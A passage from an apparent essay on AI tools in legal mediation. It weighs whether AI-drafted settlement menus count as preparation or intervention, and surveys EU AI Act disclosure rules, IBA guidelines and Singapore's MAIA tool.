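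If these examples carry over to a mediation with legal effects, a table of what each town has said would probably count as preparation. A ranked menu of settlements probably would not, even without any argument, because ranking evaluates the options and is close to the final decision. The Commission's test concerns influence on the outcome, while the American Bar Association's Opinion 518 concerns what a mediator may say. A menu that lists only P, without argument, would comply with Opinion 518 but might fail the Commission's test.

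McLaughlin asked a UNCITRAL panel in 2026 whether it counts as preparation or intervention when an AI system generates a settlement structure and a human mediator presents it essentially unchanged. He left the question open. Calling it preparation is easier to defend if the mediator had other proposals to compare it with and the time to reject it. If the mediator merely reads it out, the parties may give the system's choice more weight because a human presented it.

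The parties might not learn that a proposal came from an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) lists an exception for tools that only assist a human who gives the final response, which could cover a mediator reading out an AI system's proposal. The International Bar Association's guidelines of June 2025, which McLaughlin describes as the first written specifically for AI in mediation, address neutrality and the parties' freedom to decide, but they are voluntary.

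The Singapore International Mediation Centre's MAIA, launched in 2024, comes close to this format. It writes chronologies and tables of where the parties agree and differ, using only documents that the parties upload. Professionals check its output, and it takes no part in the mediation sessions. But it also drafts initial settlement agreements for the parties' lawyers to revise, and if the lawyers change nothing, McLaughlin's question applies here too.
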